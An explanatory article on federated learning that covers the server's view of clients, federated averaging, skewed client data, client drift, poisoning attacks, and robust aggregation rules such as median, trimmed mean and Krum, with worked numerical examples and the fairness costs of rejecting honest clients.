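# How to tell what individual clients are doing in federated learning

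## What does the server see when clients train on private data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without gathering the data in one place. These parties, called *clients*, can be phones, hospitals, banks or other companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central computer, the *server*, which combines the results into a single *global model*. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind.

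The *operator*, the person or team that runs the server, receives models from the clients but not the data used to train them. When a client's model looks odd or the global model gets worse, the operator has to work out why from what the clients chose or were programmed to send.

### Why the data stay with the clients

The first applications were phone keyboards and photo apps. A keyboard model learns best from what people type, but that includes passwords and private messages. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that public text is a poor substitute because people write chat messages differently from Wikipedia articles.

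For organisations, the obstacle to pooling data is often the law. In the United States, the health privacy statute HIPAA restricts the sharing of patient records, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes how such rules kept medical models inside single institutions. *Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente, Soares and Jakovetić, 2025) adds the European and Californian data protection laws, and also notes that networked sensors produce so much data that sending it all to one place could overload the network. Medicine remains the standard example. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) notes that a disease may have plenty of patients in total while their records are scattered across many health systems that cannot easily pool them.

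### One round of training

Training runs in *rounds*. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *FedDebug*, a paper on finding faults in federated systems, use the example of hospitals that train a shared model on X-ray images. A round goes like this:

1. **Broadcast.** The server picks the clients for the round and sends each of them the current global model, with instructions such as how many passes to make over the data.
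2. **Local training.** Each hospital trains that model on its own labelled images.
3. **Return.** Each hospital sends back its trained model, or the *update*, meaning the change that training made to the model's parameters.
4. **Averaging.** The server averages the returned models into a new global model, and the next round starts from there.

The usual rule for the last step is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced:

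$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set of parameters that client $k$ returns in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it has, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all clients in the round. The server weights each client's parameters in proportion to its number of examples.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and predicts that every patient stays in hospital $w$ days after an operation. The global model starts with $w = 4$. Three hospitals take part, and one step of local training moves $w$ halfway towards the hospital's average stay.

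- Hospital A has 100 patients who stayed 10 days on average. It returns 7.
- Hospital B has 300 patients who stayed 6 days on average. It returns 5.
- Hospital C has 600 patients who stayed 4 days on average. It returns 4.

The new global model is 0.1 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.6 days. Averaging the updates (+3, +1 and 0) with the same weights and adding the result to 4 gives the same answer. Another round brings the model to 4.9, and later rounds move it closer to 5.2, the average over all 1,000 patients, though nobody ever pools their records.

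The operator sees a 7 from Hospital A but can't tell from the number what produced it. It might come from a ward full of difficult cases or from a clerk who mistyped the discharge dates.

In a toy model with one known training step, the operator could work back from 7 to the hospital's average of 10. Real models have far too many parameters for that, and clients take many steps before they report. A client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes over them in batches of 50 takes 240 steps, and the server receives only the result of the last step.

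Every round begins with the server broadcasting a model, because the clients need a common starting point for averaging to work. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two networks performed poorly when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. The common starting point also helps the operator, because any difference between two returned models must have arisen on the clients' side during that round.

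### Federations of phones and federations of organisations

*Cross-device* federated learning (for example, across millions of phones) and *cross-silo* federated learning (for example, across five hospitals) follow the same four steps, but they leave the operator in very different positions. The typical figures below come from Avent and colleagues.

| | Phones (cross-device) | Organisations (cross-silo) |
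|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | Up to about 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | Most or all |
| How often one client takes part | Probably once per training task | Potentially every round |
| Identity | No client identifiers | Each client has a name the server can address |
| Availability | A fraction at any time | Almost always |

The boundaries are loose. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, also put the usual maximum number of organisations at about a hundred, while *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds. The field guide adds that a single phone may hold less data than a single organisation.

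Google's system shows how little an operator may know about a phone. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that phones join only while idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server picks a few hundred phones from perhaps tens of thousands available. It invites 130% of the number it needs, because 6% to 10% drop out and it ignores the slowest. Training the model that predicts the next word on Google's keyboard took 3,000 rounds over five days and involved 1.5 million users, or 500 a round if each took part once.

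Those phones take part anonymously. The system checks that the device and the app are genuine, but not whose they are, and it writes nothing from a round to permanent storage until it has combined the updates. An operator therefore cannot go back later and look up what a particular phone sent. The mix of clients also changes with the time of day. In a mostly American population, four times as many phones took part at the busiest hour as at the quietest.

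Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues, in *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, trained a model on two clients, a Danish and a Norwegian registry. The operator knows who the clients are and can contact them, but could hardly tell from the finished model's test scores that Norway had taken part. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.805 on Danish test patients and 0.791 on Norwegian ones. A model trained on the Danish data alone scored 0.806 and 0.791.

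*Partial participation*, where only some clients join each round, affects every method an operator might try. An operator can compare a client with its own past only if the client returns under the same name, which is normal among hospitals and rare among phones. Avent and colleagues observe that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant in a federation of phones but could do enormous damage among a few organisations.

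### What reaches the server

Gill and colleagues list what an operator can record in an ordinary federation. For each client and round it comes to:

- the returned model, which means every parameter in it;
- the number of training examples;
- the loss (the size of the model's errors) and the accuracy that the client measured on its own data;
- training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes;
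- how long the client took to respond.

The server can measure the response time itself, but it has to trust the client for everything else on the list. If Hospital A in the example above claimed 900 patients instead of 100, its weight would rise from a tenth to a half, and the global model would give 5.67 days instead of 4.6. The averaging formula has no check for false counts. Large companies have not solved this problem either. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), which reviews production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, says that checking the work done on the client's side can be difficult. Many deployments also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot see the individual models either.

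Training happens on the client, and the server never receives the examples or their labels. The operator cannot watch a client prepare its data or check that it ran the program it received. If a bug on one client inverts the pixels of every image, the server receives a model trained on negatives and no sign of the bug. Google logs technical details from phones, including memory use, software version and error codes, and Bonawitz and colleagues have used these logs to find faults. An operator can learn from them that training crashed after the model loaded, but not what data the model learned from.

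Updates can still contain private information. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model with one parameter per word, where the nonzero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user typed. Updates from most models are harder to interpret, both for operators with good intentions and for anyone trying to spy on users.

### Uneven data and the Dirichlet alpha

Statisticians call data IID, "independent and identically distributed", when every example is a separate draw from the same source. If someone shuffled all the examples and dealt them out to the clients, each client would hold a fair sample of the whole. Real clients hold *non-IID* data. A children's hospital and a cancer centre see different patients, and one phone owner types fifty times as much as another. A model can then fit one client's data well but the whole population badly.

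Experiments most often study *label skew*, where clients hold different proportions of the classes. Most researchers have no real federation to work with, so they split a public dataset among artificial clients and draw each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random shares that add up to one. A single number, alpha, sets how uneven the shares are.

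A lower alpha makes the clients' data more skewed. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and both classes have the same alpha. At an alpha of 100, about 95 clients in 100 will have between 43% and 57% cats. At 1, every share of cats from none to all is equally likely. At 0.1, about three quarters of the clients will have one animal in at least 95% of their pictures.

*Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) used this method to measure how skew affects accuracy. The study split 50,000 images from ten classes among 100 clients, 500 images each, and trained at eight levels of alpha. With five clients per round and one pass over the data, the accuracy of federated averaging fell to around 35% when the data was most skewed, compared with 86% for a model trained on all the data in one place. Accuracy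 stayed above 75% when the server carried part of its earlier updates forward. Every client was honest and had the same amount of data, so a poor global model is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing.

Alphas from different papers are often not comparable. Hsu and colleagues divide alpha among the classes, so with ten equally common classes, each gets a tenth of it. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives each class the full alpha and describes 0.5 as severe. With ten classes, that equals an alpha of 5 under Hsu and colleagues' convention. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) follows their convention and tests ten-class data at values from 100 down to 0, a scale on which 5 is fairly mild. A claim that a detection tool "works at alpha 0.5" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention the experimenters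 used.

### Faulty clients, malicious clients and poisoning

A *faulty client* damages the global model without meaning to. Its staff may have mislabelled images, its camera may have a low resolution, or its software may garble the data before training. A *malicious client* damages or manipulates the global model on purpose. Gill and colleagues call both "faulty", which is reasonable if the aim is only to find and remove the client, but the difference matters if a client tries to avoid detection.

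*Poisoning* is deliberate corruption, and it takes two forms. In *data poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the training data and then lets training run normally. In *model poisoning*, the attacker alters the model or update that goes to the server, and can send any numbers. Avent and colleagues suspect that model poisoning is more powerful, because bad data can affect the global model only through the update.

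Some attackers want to corrupt the global model without making it fail visibly. Avent and colleagues describe one who adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The finished model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but classifies green cars with the mark as birds. This is a *backdoor*, and it may not noticeably change the model's overall accuracy.

### Why ordinary debugging does not work

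When a conventional model performs badly, engineers inspect the examples it got wrong, look for outliers, and relabel a sample by hand. Avent and colleagues called the lack of a way to do this privately a major open problem. They discussed a proposal to train a generative model across the clients, with privacy protection, and inspect the artificial examples it produces, but they doubted that these were yet faithful enough. Engineers at Google tested their models on stand-in data, such as Wikipedia text in place of typed messages. Such tests will expose a broken model design but not a client with wrong labels.

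Gill and colleagues assume that the operator has no test data, which is too strict for some federations. Avent and colleagues count scoring a model on standard datasets as part of a typical workflow. An operator with even a small *probe set*, a set of inputs kept on the server, can run every client's model on it and compare the outputs. The comparison shows that a model differs from the rest, but the operator still has to guess why.

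Other software debugging methods also work poorly here. Pausing the system to inspect it would stop training on every client, and some might lose data they have no room to store. Rerunning a bad round may involve different clients. Asking clients to test one another's models uses their computing time and may leak private information.

One client's bad data can also raise the losses that other clients report, through the global model. In a case that Gill and colleagues sketch, an operator notices that several hospitals are reporting high training losses. The cause is one hospital where inexperienced staff mislabelled the X-rays. The server included that hospital's model in the average and sent the result to every client in the next broadcast, which raised the losses at hospitals whose own data were fine.

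## Why is an unusual client not always a harmful one?

An operator who notices an odd client has to decide whether to keep it. Three questions bear on the decision, and it is easy to treat them as one: is the client unusual, does it harm the global model, and does it mean to? Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, in *FedVal*, put the difficulty in their subtitle: "different good or different bad". The three answers can come apart:

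| Client | Unusual? | Harms the global model? | On purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's hospital with correct records of rare diseases | Yes | Depends on which patients the model will serve | No |
| Hospital whose staff mislabelled the X-rays | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clinic whose camera is always out of focus | Yes, after some rounds | Usually | No |
| Phone that has taken part only once | Often, for lack of a record | Not for that reason | No |
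| Attacker who keeps the update within the normal range | No | Yes | Yes |

Attackers can look more ordinary than honest clients. *Coward* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, reports a malicious client whose updates were slightly smaller than those of most honest clients, some of which held large and very skewed datasets. *Fairis* (2026) describes attackers who make the model worse for a chosen group of people while keeping its overall accuracy almost unchanged, and a search for outliers would miss them.

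### Different causes, similar updates

Rare data and wrong labels both raise a client's loss. The model makes many errors on rare cases because it has learned from few of them, and many on mislabelled cases because the labels contradict what it learned elsewhere. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this makes two kinds of method fail. Methods that give more weight to clients with a high loss, in order to help badly served clients, also increase the influence of wrong labels. Methods that give those clients less weight, in order to guard against wrong labels, also reduce the influence of rare data.

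Wu and colleagues ask each client to report, along with its loss, how clearly the model separates its examples into groups, which does not depend on the labels. A high loss with clear separation suggests wrong labels, while a high loss with poor separation suggests rare data. On skin disease images, with about a tenth of the clients holding mislabelled data, the method raised accuracy on the worse-served type of image from 38% under federated averaging to 54%. However, the clients calculate both numbers themselves, so a dishonest client could report false ones.

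A defective instrument can do harm without anyone intending it. In *Robust Federated Anomaly Detection Using Dual-Signal Autoencoders*, Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2025) consider a hospital whose endoscope, the camera doctors use to look at kidney stones inside the body, is permanently blurry. The clients train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar kinds of image well, so a badly rebuilt image suggests a defect. At the hospital with the blurry camera, the client's copy learns to rebuild blurry images well. Once the server averages that copy into the global model, every hospital gets a model that is worse at noticing blur. The paper calls such a client an "expert forger", although the hospital isn't deceiving anyone and may not know about the fault.

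Their method gives less weight to a client if the global model has a high error on its images or if local training changes the model a lot. A hospital with sharp images of rare stones could meet both conditions and be wrongly given less weight. The experiment could not test for this mistake because all 20 simulated clients had the same mix of stone types. The method also did not solve the problem that motivated it. At the second-highest level of severity, the finished model spotted defocused and motion-blurred images about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

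A client can also look suspicious because the operator has seen little of it. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi (2026) give each client a trust score, with a tenth of the weight on the share of the last ten rounds that the client joined. A newcomer therefore scores lower than a regular participant that sends an identical update. An ordinary client can also look unusual when the clients selected for a round do not represent the whole population, which *FedEve* (2025) calls "period drift".

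Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, argue that updates alone are not always enough to tell good clients from bad ones. In their example, a model learns the logical function OR, which gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. Five clients have examples of the input (0, 1) but none of (1, 0). A sixth client has the only examples of (1, 0), correctly labelled 1. If the task were instead to copy the second input, the five clients' data would be the same, because both rules give the same answers on it, but the sixth client's labels would be wrong and its model harmful.

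The server receives the same six models in either case, so a test that uses only those models must reject a good client under one task or accept a harmful one under the other. An operator who knows the right answer for (1, 0) can avoid this by checking the models' answers to that input. In a real federation, this check requires correctly labelled examples of the rare cases, which the operator may not have.

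### Client drift

Even when clients have correct data and working equipment, their models move apart during a round because each client trains alone. *Client drift* is the movement of these local models away from the model that would suit all the clients best. *Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (2026) explains that drift grows with the differences between the clients' data and with the number of training steps they take before the server averages their models.

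Suppose the global model of the three hospitals from the previous section has reached 5.2 days, the average over all their patients. Each hospital still moves it halfway towards its own average of 10, 6 or 4 days:

- Hospital A, with 100 patients, returns 7.6, an update of +2.4.
- Hospital B, with 300 patients, returns 5.6, an update of +0.4.
- Hospital C, with 600 patients, returns 4.6, an update of −0.6.

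Weighted by patient numbers, the updates cancel (0.24 + 0.12 − 0.36 = 0) and the model stays at 5.2. Training has succeeded and no hospital is faulty, yet Hospital A will keep sending an update four times as large as Hospital C's in every round. Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, make the general point that clients' pulls on the model can be large and still cancel at the best shared model. Forcing the clients to agree could destroy that solution. They also cite image experiments in which accuracy was lower when clients differed less.

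The updates no longer cancel if the clients do unequal amounts of work. If Hospital A takes two training steps per round while the others take one, its model moves three quarters of the way to the hospital's own average, and the global model settles at about 5.43 days. That value is wrong, even though every hospital trained honestly on correct data.

*SCAFFOLD* (2019), an early paper on client drift, corrects for it by having each client record how its training tends to differ from the other clients' and adjust for the difference at each step. Each client has to keep this record between rounds, so the method suits hospitals better than phones that take part once.

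Nearly all clients look divergent in the early rounds. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the product of two forces. Local training draws each client towards its own best model, and the server periodically pulls them all back to the average. The clients behave more or less at random at first and become coherent as training goes on.

In *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence*, Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues (2026) used pictures of clothing to measure how differently each client's model and the global model grouped 128 probe images. Every client diverged strongly in the first rounds. At a Dirichlet alpha of 10 or 1, the clients then settled down, but at 0.1 some honest clients kept deviating. In a second experiment, one client in ten had noisy, rotated or blurred images, and it stood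 out clearly from the rest. That experiment used an alpha of 1, so it does not show that the method can pick out a faulty client among honest ones that also keep deviating.

Early similarity is also weak evidence that a client is harmless. In the kidney stone experiment, clients with clean images and clients with corrupted ones were indistinguishable in round 1, so an operator who cleared clients at that point would have missed the bad cameras. The corrupted clients began to drift away by round 10, and the two groups were clearly separate by round 20.

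### Harmful to whom?

Whether a client harms the global model depends on the people the model will serve. Take a new example, in which client C has many examples of rare cases. Without C, the model is right on 94% of common cases and 40% of rare ones. With C, it is right on 90% of common cases and 80% of rare ones. If $r$ is the share of rare cases in the population, overall accuracy in per cent is

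$$\text{without C: } 94 - 54r \qquad \text{with C: } 90 - 10r$$

The two are equal when $44r = 4$, so $r$ is 4/44, or about 9%.

| Share of rare cases | Accuracy without C | Accuracy with C |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 91.3% | 89.5% |
| 9.1% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 88.0% |

C lowers overall accuracy unless rare cases exceed about 9% of the population. An operator whose test set contains no rare cases sees only a four-point drop in accuracy. A small test set is almost as bad. If 5% of 200 test cases are rare, C adds four correct answers among those ten cases, which the operator could easily attribute to chance.

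Overall accuracy is only one way to judge a client's effect. Wu and colleagues aim to make the model as good as possible for the group on which it performs worst. By that standard, C helps however few rare cases there are, because it raises the lowest group accuracy from 40% to 80%. Clients may also disagree about whether C helps. *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) points out that the best model for everyone's data can perform worse for a particular client than a model the client trained alone. A hospital that sees only common cases has good reason to prefer the federation without C.

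Whether unusual data is rare or defective depends on what the model is for. Wu and colleagues created their "rare" data by adding random noise to some clients' images. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues count the same kind of noise as corruption, and Pérez-Corral and colleagues use it to simulate an anomalous client. Noisy training images are useful if the finished model has to read images from old, noisy equipment, but probably not if every hospital is about to replace that equipment.

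### Delayed and diluted harm

Harm can show up several rounds after its cause. Suppose patients stay 5 days on average at each of ten equally sized hospitals, but a software fault at one hospital adds 10 days to every recorded stay. The global model starts by predicting 5 days. In each round, every hospital moves its copy of the model halfway towards the average in its own records, and the server averages the copies. The global model's prediction is too high by 0.5 days after one round, 0.75 after two, 0.88 after three and 0.94 after four. If the operator investigates only when predictions are off by at least 0.9 days, the investigation starts after round 4, although the faulty records have affected the model since round 1.

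Averaging also hides the size of the fault. The hospital's records are wrong by 10 days, but the global model is never wrong by more than one day. With a hundred hospitals instead of ten, it would never be wrong by more than a tenth of a day. If the faulty client takes part only in the first round, as a phone might, the error halves in every later round and never triggers the alarm. Rance and Svoboda note that a single malicious model is also unlikely to have much effect after averaging, which is why attackers scale up what they send, but a hospital with a software fault has no reason to do that. Averaging also weakens useful knowledge that only one client has.

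The benefits of a client's updates can also appear late. Rance and Svoboda tested a rule that rejects clients whose updates make the model's accuracy less even across groups. In a small artificial task, one client out of six had the only examples of a certain input. Its updates made accuracy less even at first, so the rule rejected it, although the finished model needed those examples. Accuracy on that client's data was 75% with the rule and 100% without it.

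### Honest clients mistaken for attackers

Rance and Svoboda also ran the OR example with two robust aggregation rules, which discard the models or parameter values furthest from the rest. Each rule was set to handle one attacker, although there was none. Both rejected the sixth client, and accuracy on its data fell from 100% to 50%, while accuracy on the other five clients' data stayed at 100%. The example is deliberately extreme. On census records spread evenly among clients, the same rules widened the accuracy gap between common and uncommon data by only about 0.5 percentage points in one case and 2 in the other.

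Shrestha and Joshi measured the mistakes on a larger scale, with 50 clients learning to recognise handwritten digits. A fifth of the clients were attackers who relabelled every digit as the next one up. The server tested each update on 1,000 images of its own, then compared the test result and the update's size and direction with those of the other clients in the round.

| | Attackers' updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
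|---|---|---|
| Alpha 0.5, no attackers | – | 10.1% |
| Alpha 0.5, with attackers | 95.8% | 9.7% |
| Alpha 0.1, with attackers | 88.6% | 23.1% |

Honest clients outnumbered attackers four to one, so at an alpha of 0.1 about half of the rejected updates came from honest clients. Shrestha and Joshi did not establish which honest clients were rejected, or whether those with small or very skewed datasets were rejected most often. They suggest putting suspicious clients on probation instead of applying one permanent threshold.

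Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, checked whose updates get rejected in a form of federated learning that deliberately enlarges the updates of clients with a high loss, so that the global model improves for the people it serves worst. A filter that rejects large updates undermines this goal. Across four datasets, such a filter rejected 22% to 36% of the fifth of honest updates with the highest loss, and up to 92% under one attack.

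FUSE, the method Sun and colleagues propose, rejected between 0% and 9.7% of the same group. It uses 20 trusted, labelled examples per class to check whether an update could have come from honest training on some mixture of the classes. Its guarantees assume that clients differ only in how much of each class they have, so they do not cover a children's hospital whose X-rays of a disease look different from an adult hospital's. The operator also has to set the expected number of attackers in advance. When Sun and colleagues left that setting at four but removed all the attackers, FUSE rejected honest clients instead. Accuracy hardly changed, so an operator watching only accuracy would not have noticed.

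These results fit earlier work by Touat and colleagues. As *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) summarises it, standard defences can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) predicts the same problem among networked devices, where differences in sensors and device quality make honest updates vary even more. However, most of the evidence comes from artificial clients. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 121 papers and found that fewer than 10% tested their fairness methods on data from the field they were meant for. The rejection rates above show that defences do reject honest clients, but they do not reliably predict how often this would happen among real hospitals.

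Much of the harm from rejecting a client falls on the people who depend on it. Taik and colleagues point out that when a hospital is the client, the model's errors affect its patients and doctors. Clients that serve minority populations are also more likely to be short of data and computing power, which already puts them at risk of exclusion. In the worked example, removing C halves the accuracy for patients with rare conditions, who have no say in the decision. The client may also lose credit, rewards and the right to take part later, which Shrestha and Joshi note can depend on acceptance.

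### Excluding a client without knowing why

An operator may still reasonably exclude a client without knowing its motive. If one hospital's blurry camera makes the global model miss defects at every hospital, patients are harmed even though the staff meant well. In a federation of anonymous phones, the operator usually cannot investigate and loses little by ignoring one phone among thousands. *FairEquityFL* (Islam et al., 2025) takes this approach for networks of connected vehicles. It temporarily suspends any client that crosses a threshold for accuracy or loss, accepting less equal participation in return for better performance and security.

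This is a good argument for acting against clients that do harm, but a weak one when a client is only unusual. A loss threshold would suspend client C along with the mislabelled hospital, and the operator would need test data that include rare cases to tell them apart. Suspension is at least reversible, and the operator can also reduce a client's weight instead of removing it. In Shrestha and Joshi's most skewed setting, weighting clients by trust while accepting every update gave 96.4% accuracy, compared with 95.3% when the server also rejected suspicious updates.

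Whether a client means harm matters more when the operator decides what to do next. A hospital with a blurry camera needs to be told about the problem so it can replace the camera and rejoin. But an attacker who learns which test led to the exclusion can return with an update designed to pass it.

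## What can be learned from the updates and losses that clients send?

An operator with no test data still has the clients' updates and the losses they report. Several automatic methods use only these, comparing a client either with the other clients in the round or with its own earlier rounds. All of them require that the server can read each client's update separately.

### Distance and angle

An update is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, so it has a length and a direction like an arrow on a map. The *Euclidean distance* between two updates is the straight line between the tips of their arrows. *Cosine similarity* ignores length and depends only on the angle:

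$$d(u,v) = \sqrt{\sum_j (u_j - v_j)^2} \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Many methods use the *cosine distance*, which is one minus the similarity.

Suppose an honest client sends the update (3, 4). An attacker who doubles it sends (6, 8), which is 5 units away but has a cosine similarity of 1, so an angle test misses it. An attacker who reverses it sends (−3, −4), which has a cosine similarity of −1. An angle test and a distance test can both catch the reversed update, but the distance test may miss it if the updates are very short, because an update and its reverse are then close together.

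The angle between two clients also depends on whether the server compares their updates or their whole models, but the distance doesn't. If the global model is (100, 100), the honest client returns the model (103, 104) and the reversing attacker returns (97, 96). The distance is 10 in both comparisons. The updates point in opposite directions, but the angle between the models is only about half a degree because both contain the same starting point.

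Later sections cover tools that run the clients' models and compare their activations (the signals inside a network) or, in Federated Behavioural Shields, their behaviour.

### The median absolute deviation

To find outliers, the server can give each client a single number, such as the distance between its update and a typical one. Suppose five clients have distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0. The test then takes four steps:

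1. Find the median distance, which is 1.2.
2. Find how far each client is from the median: 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 2.8.
3. Take the median of those differences, which is 0.1. This is the *median absolute deviation*.
4. Flag every client whose difference exceeds a chosen multiple of it. With a multiple of three, the limit is 0.3, and only the client at 4.0 exceeds it.

The more familiar test, which flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, would miss this client. The outlier raises the mean to 1.72 and the standard deviation to 1.14, so 4.0 is just under two standard deviations from the mean. In a set of five values, none can be more than two standard deviations away. One extreme value hardly changes the median, so VADAF, a visual dashboard covered in the next section, shows the operator a median-based test.

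Now suppose the fourth distance is 2.5 instead of 1.3, because that client is a children's hospital with correct but unusual records. The median absolute deviation rises to 0.2 and the limit to 0.6, and the test flags the hospital along with the client at 4.0.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of outliers when the server combines the updates, often without identifying the clients responsible. They defend against *Byzantine* clients, which may send anything. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Brief Announcement* that a plain or weighted average cannot withstand even one such client. In a round with five clients, for example, an attacker who knows the other four updates can set the average to any target by sending five times the target, minus the sum of the other four.

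Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two replacements for the average, both applied to each parameter separately. The *coordinate-wise median* uses the middle value the clients sent. The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and chooses one of them. With $n$ clients, of which up to $f$ may be bad, it works like this:

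1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, find its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and add up the squared distances to them. The sum is the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and ignore all the others.

Suppose a model has two parameters and five clients send the updates (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3), (4, 2) and, from an attacker, (−20, 30). The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter. Krum allows for one bad client, so it scores each update using its two nearest neighbours.

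| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the four honest updates | (2.25, 2) |
| Average of all five | (−2.2, 7.6) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) |
| Trimmed mean | (1.67, 2.33) |
| Krum | (1, 2) |

All three rules give results close to the honest clients' average. The median produces a combination of values that no client sent. Krum picks the first client's update because its score of 4 is the lowest. The other honest clients score 6, 6 and 10, and the attacker scores 2,438. Because Krum discards the updates from those three honest clients, a variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead.

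Krum ignores distant updates to prevent an attack that defeats simpler rules. If the server chose the update closest to all the others, one attacker could send an enormous update to shift the group's centre, and a second could send an update at that new centre, which the server would then choose.

Each rule can withstand only a limited number of bad clients. The median and the trimmed mean both need a majority of honest clients. With the trimmed mean, the operator must also trim a share of values at each end at least equal to the share of bad clients, or a bad value may survive. Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so it needs five clients to withstand one attacker and can withstand three among ten. The operator has to set $f$ without knowing how many attackers there are.

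### Why label skew breaks the guarantees

The proofs behind these rules assume that honest clients draw their data from the same source. Yin and colleagues show why that matters. For a standard class of problems, with $m$ clients holding $n$ examples each and a share $b$ of the clients bad, no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

The first term is the unavoidable damage from bad clients, and the second is ordinary sampling error. The trimmed mean matches this limit up to constants and logarithmic factors. The damage shrinks as $n$ grows because honest clients with more data send more similar updates, so attackers can't distort the result as much without standing out. With non-IID data, more examples don't remove the differences between clients. In the earlier example, the average stay is 10 days at Hospital A and 4 days at Hospital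 C, and a million more patients at each would not close that gap.

Using the median can move the model away from the correct value even when nobody is attacking. For the same three hospitals, the updates at the correct global value of 5.2 days are +2.4, +0.4 and −0.6. The median is +0.4, so the model moves up and, over later rounds, settles at 6 days, the average at Hospital B. If the server weights the median by patient numbers, the model settles at 4 days, because Hospital C has more patients than the other two combined and its update is always the median. With three clients, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is the same as the unweighted median.

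Krum's guarantee also requires the honest updates to vary little compared with the size of the true update. At 5.2 days the true update is zero, but the hospitals' updates still differ by up to 3 days. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, list "biases in local datasets" among the failures they want to withstand, along with software bugs and attackers. That makes sense in a data centre, where engineers can shuffle the data and a biased sample means something went wrong, but a federation may have invited a client because of its biased sample.

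In classification, label skew can even make an honest client's update look like an attack when compared with another honest client's. A client with only cat pictures trains its model to answer "cat" more often, and a client with only dog pictures trains its model to answer "dog" more often. Their updates have opposite signs for the parameter that controls this tendency, as would an honest update and an attacker's reversed copy of it. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that such differences in direction are legitimate when clients see only some of the classes.

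Skew also helps attackers hide. In the MinMax attack, a malicious client pushes its update as far as it can while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The more the honest updates differ, the further it can go. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *SoK*, a benchmark of 17 defences and 15 attacks, using handwritten digits and one training step per client per round. Averaged over the defences, accuracy under MinMax was 87.2% with evenly mixed data and 27.6% at an alpha of 0.5. Accuracy on the skewed data was 93.7% without an attack, so skew lowered accuracy mainly by helping the attacker.

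The benchmark also gives each rule's average accuracy across the model-poisoning attacks. The first number in each cell is for evenly mixed data and the second for an alpha of 0.5.

| Rule | Digits, one step per round | Digits, several steps | Small photos, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2 → 47.0 | 75.1 → 56.5 | 63.5 → 56.8 |
| Median | 91.9 → 52.3 | 85.9 → 59.7 | 71.7 → 71.0 |
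| Trimmed mean | 72.6 → 39.8 | 75.1 → 48.8 | 64.1 → 64.3 |
| Krum | 70.4 → 45.5 | 72.0 → 45.8 | 73.7 → 57.5 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 → 88.3 | 93.3 → 90.8 | 72.7 → 70.8 |

On skewed digits, the trimmed mean and Krum did worse than plain averaging, which has no defence. Skew did less harm on the photographs, where the median lost less than a point and stayed 14 points ahead of plain averaging. An operator can't assume that a rule's result on one task will carry over to another.

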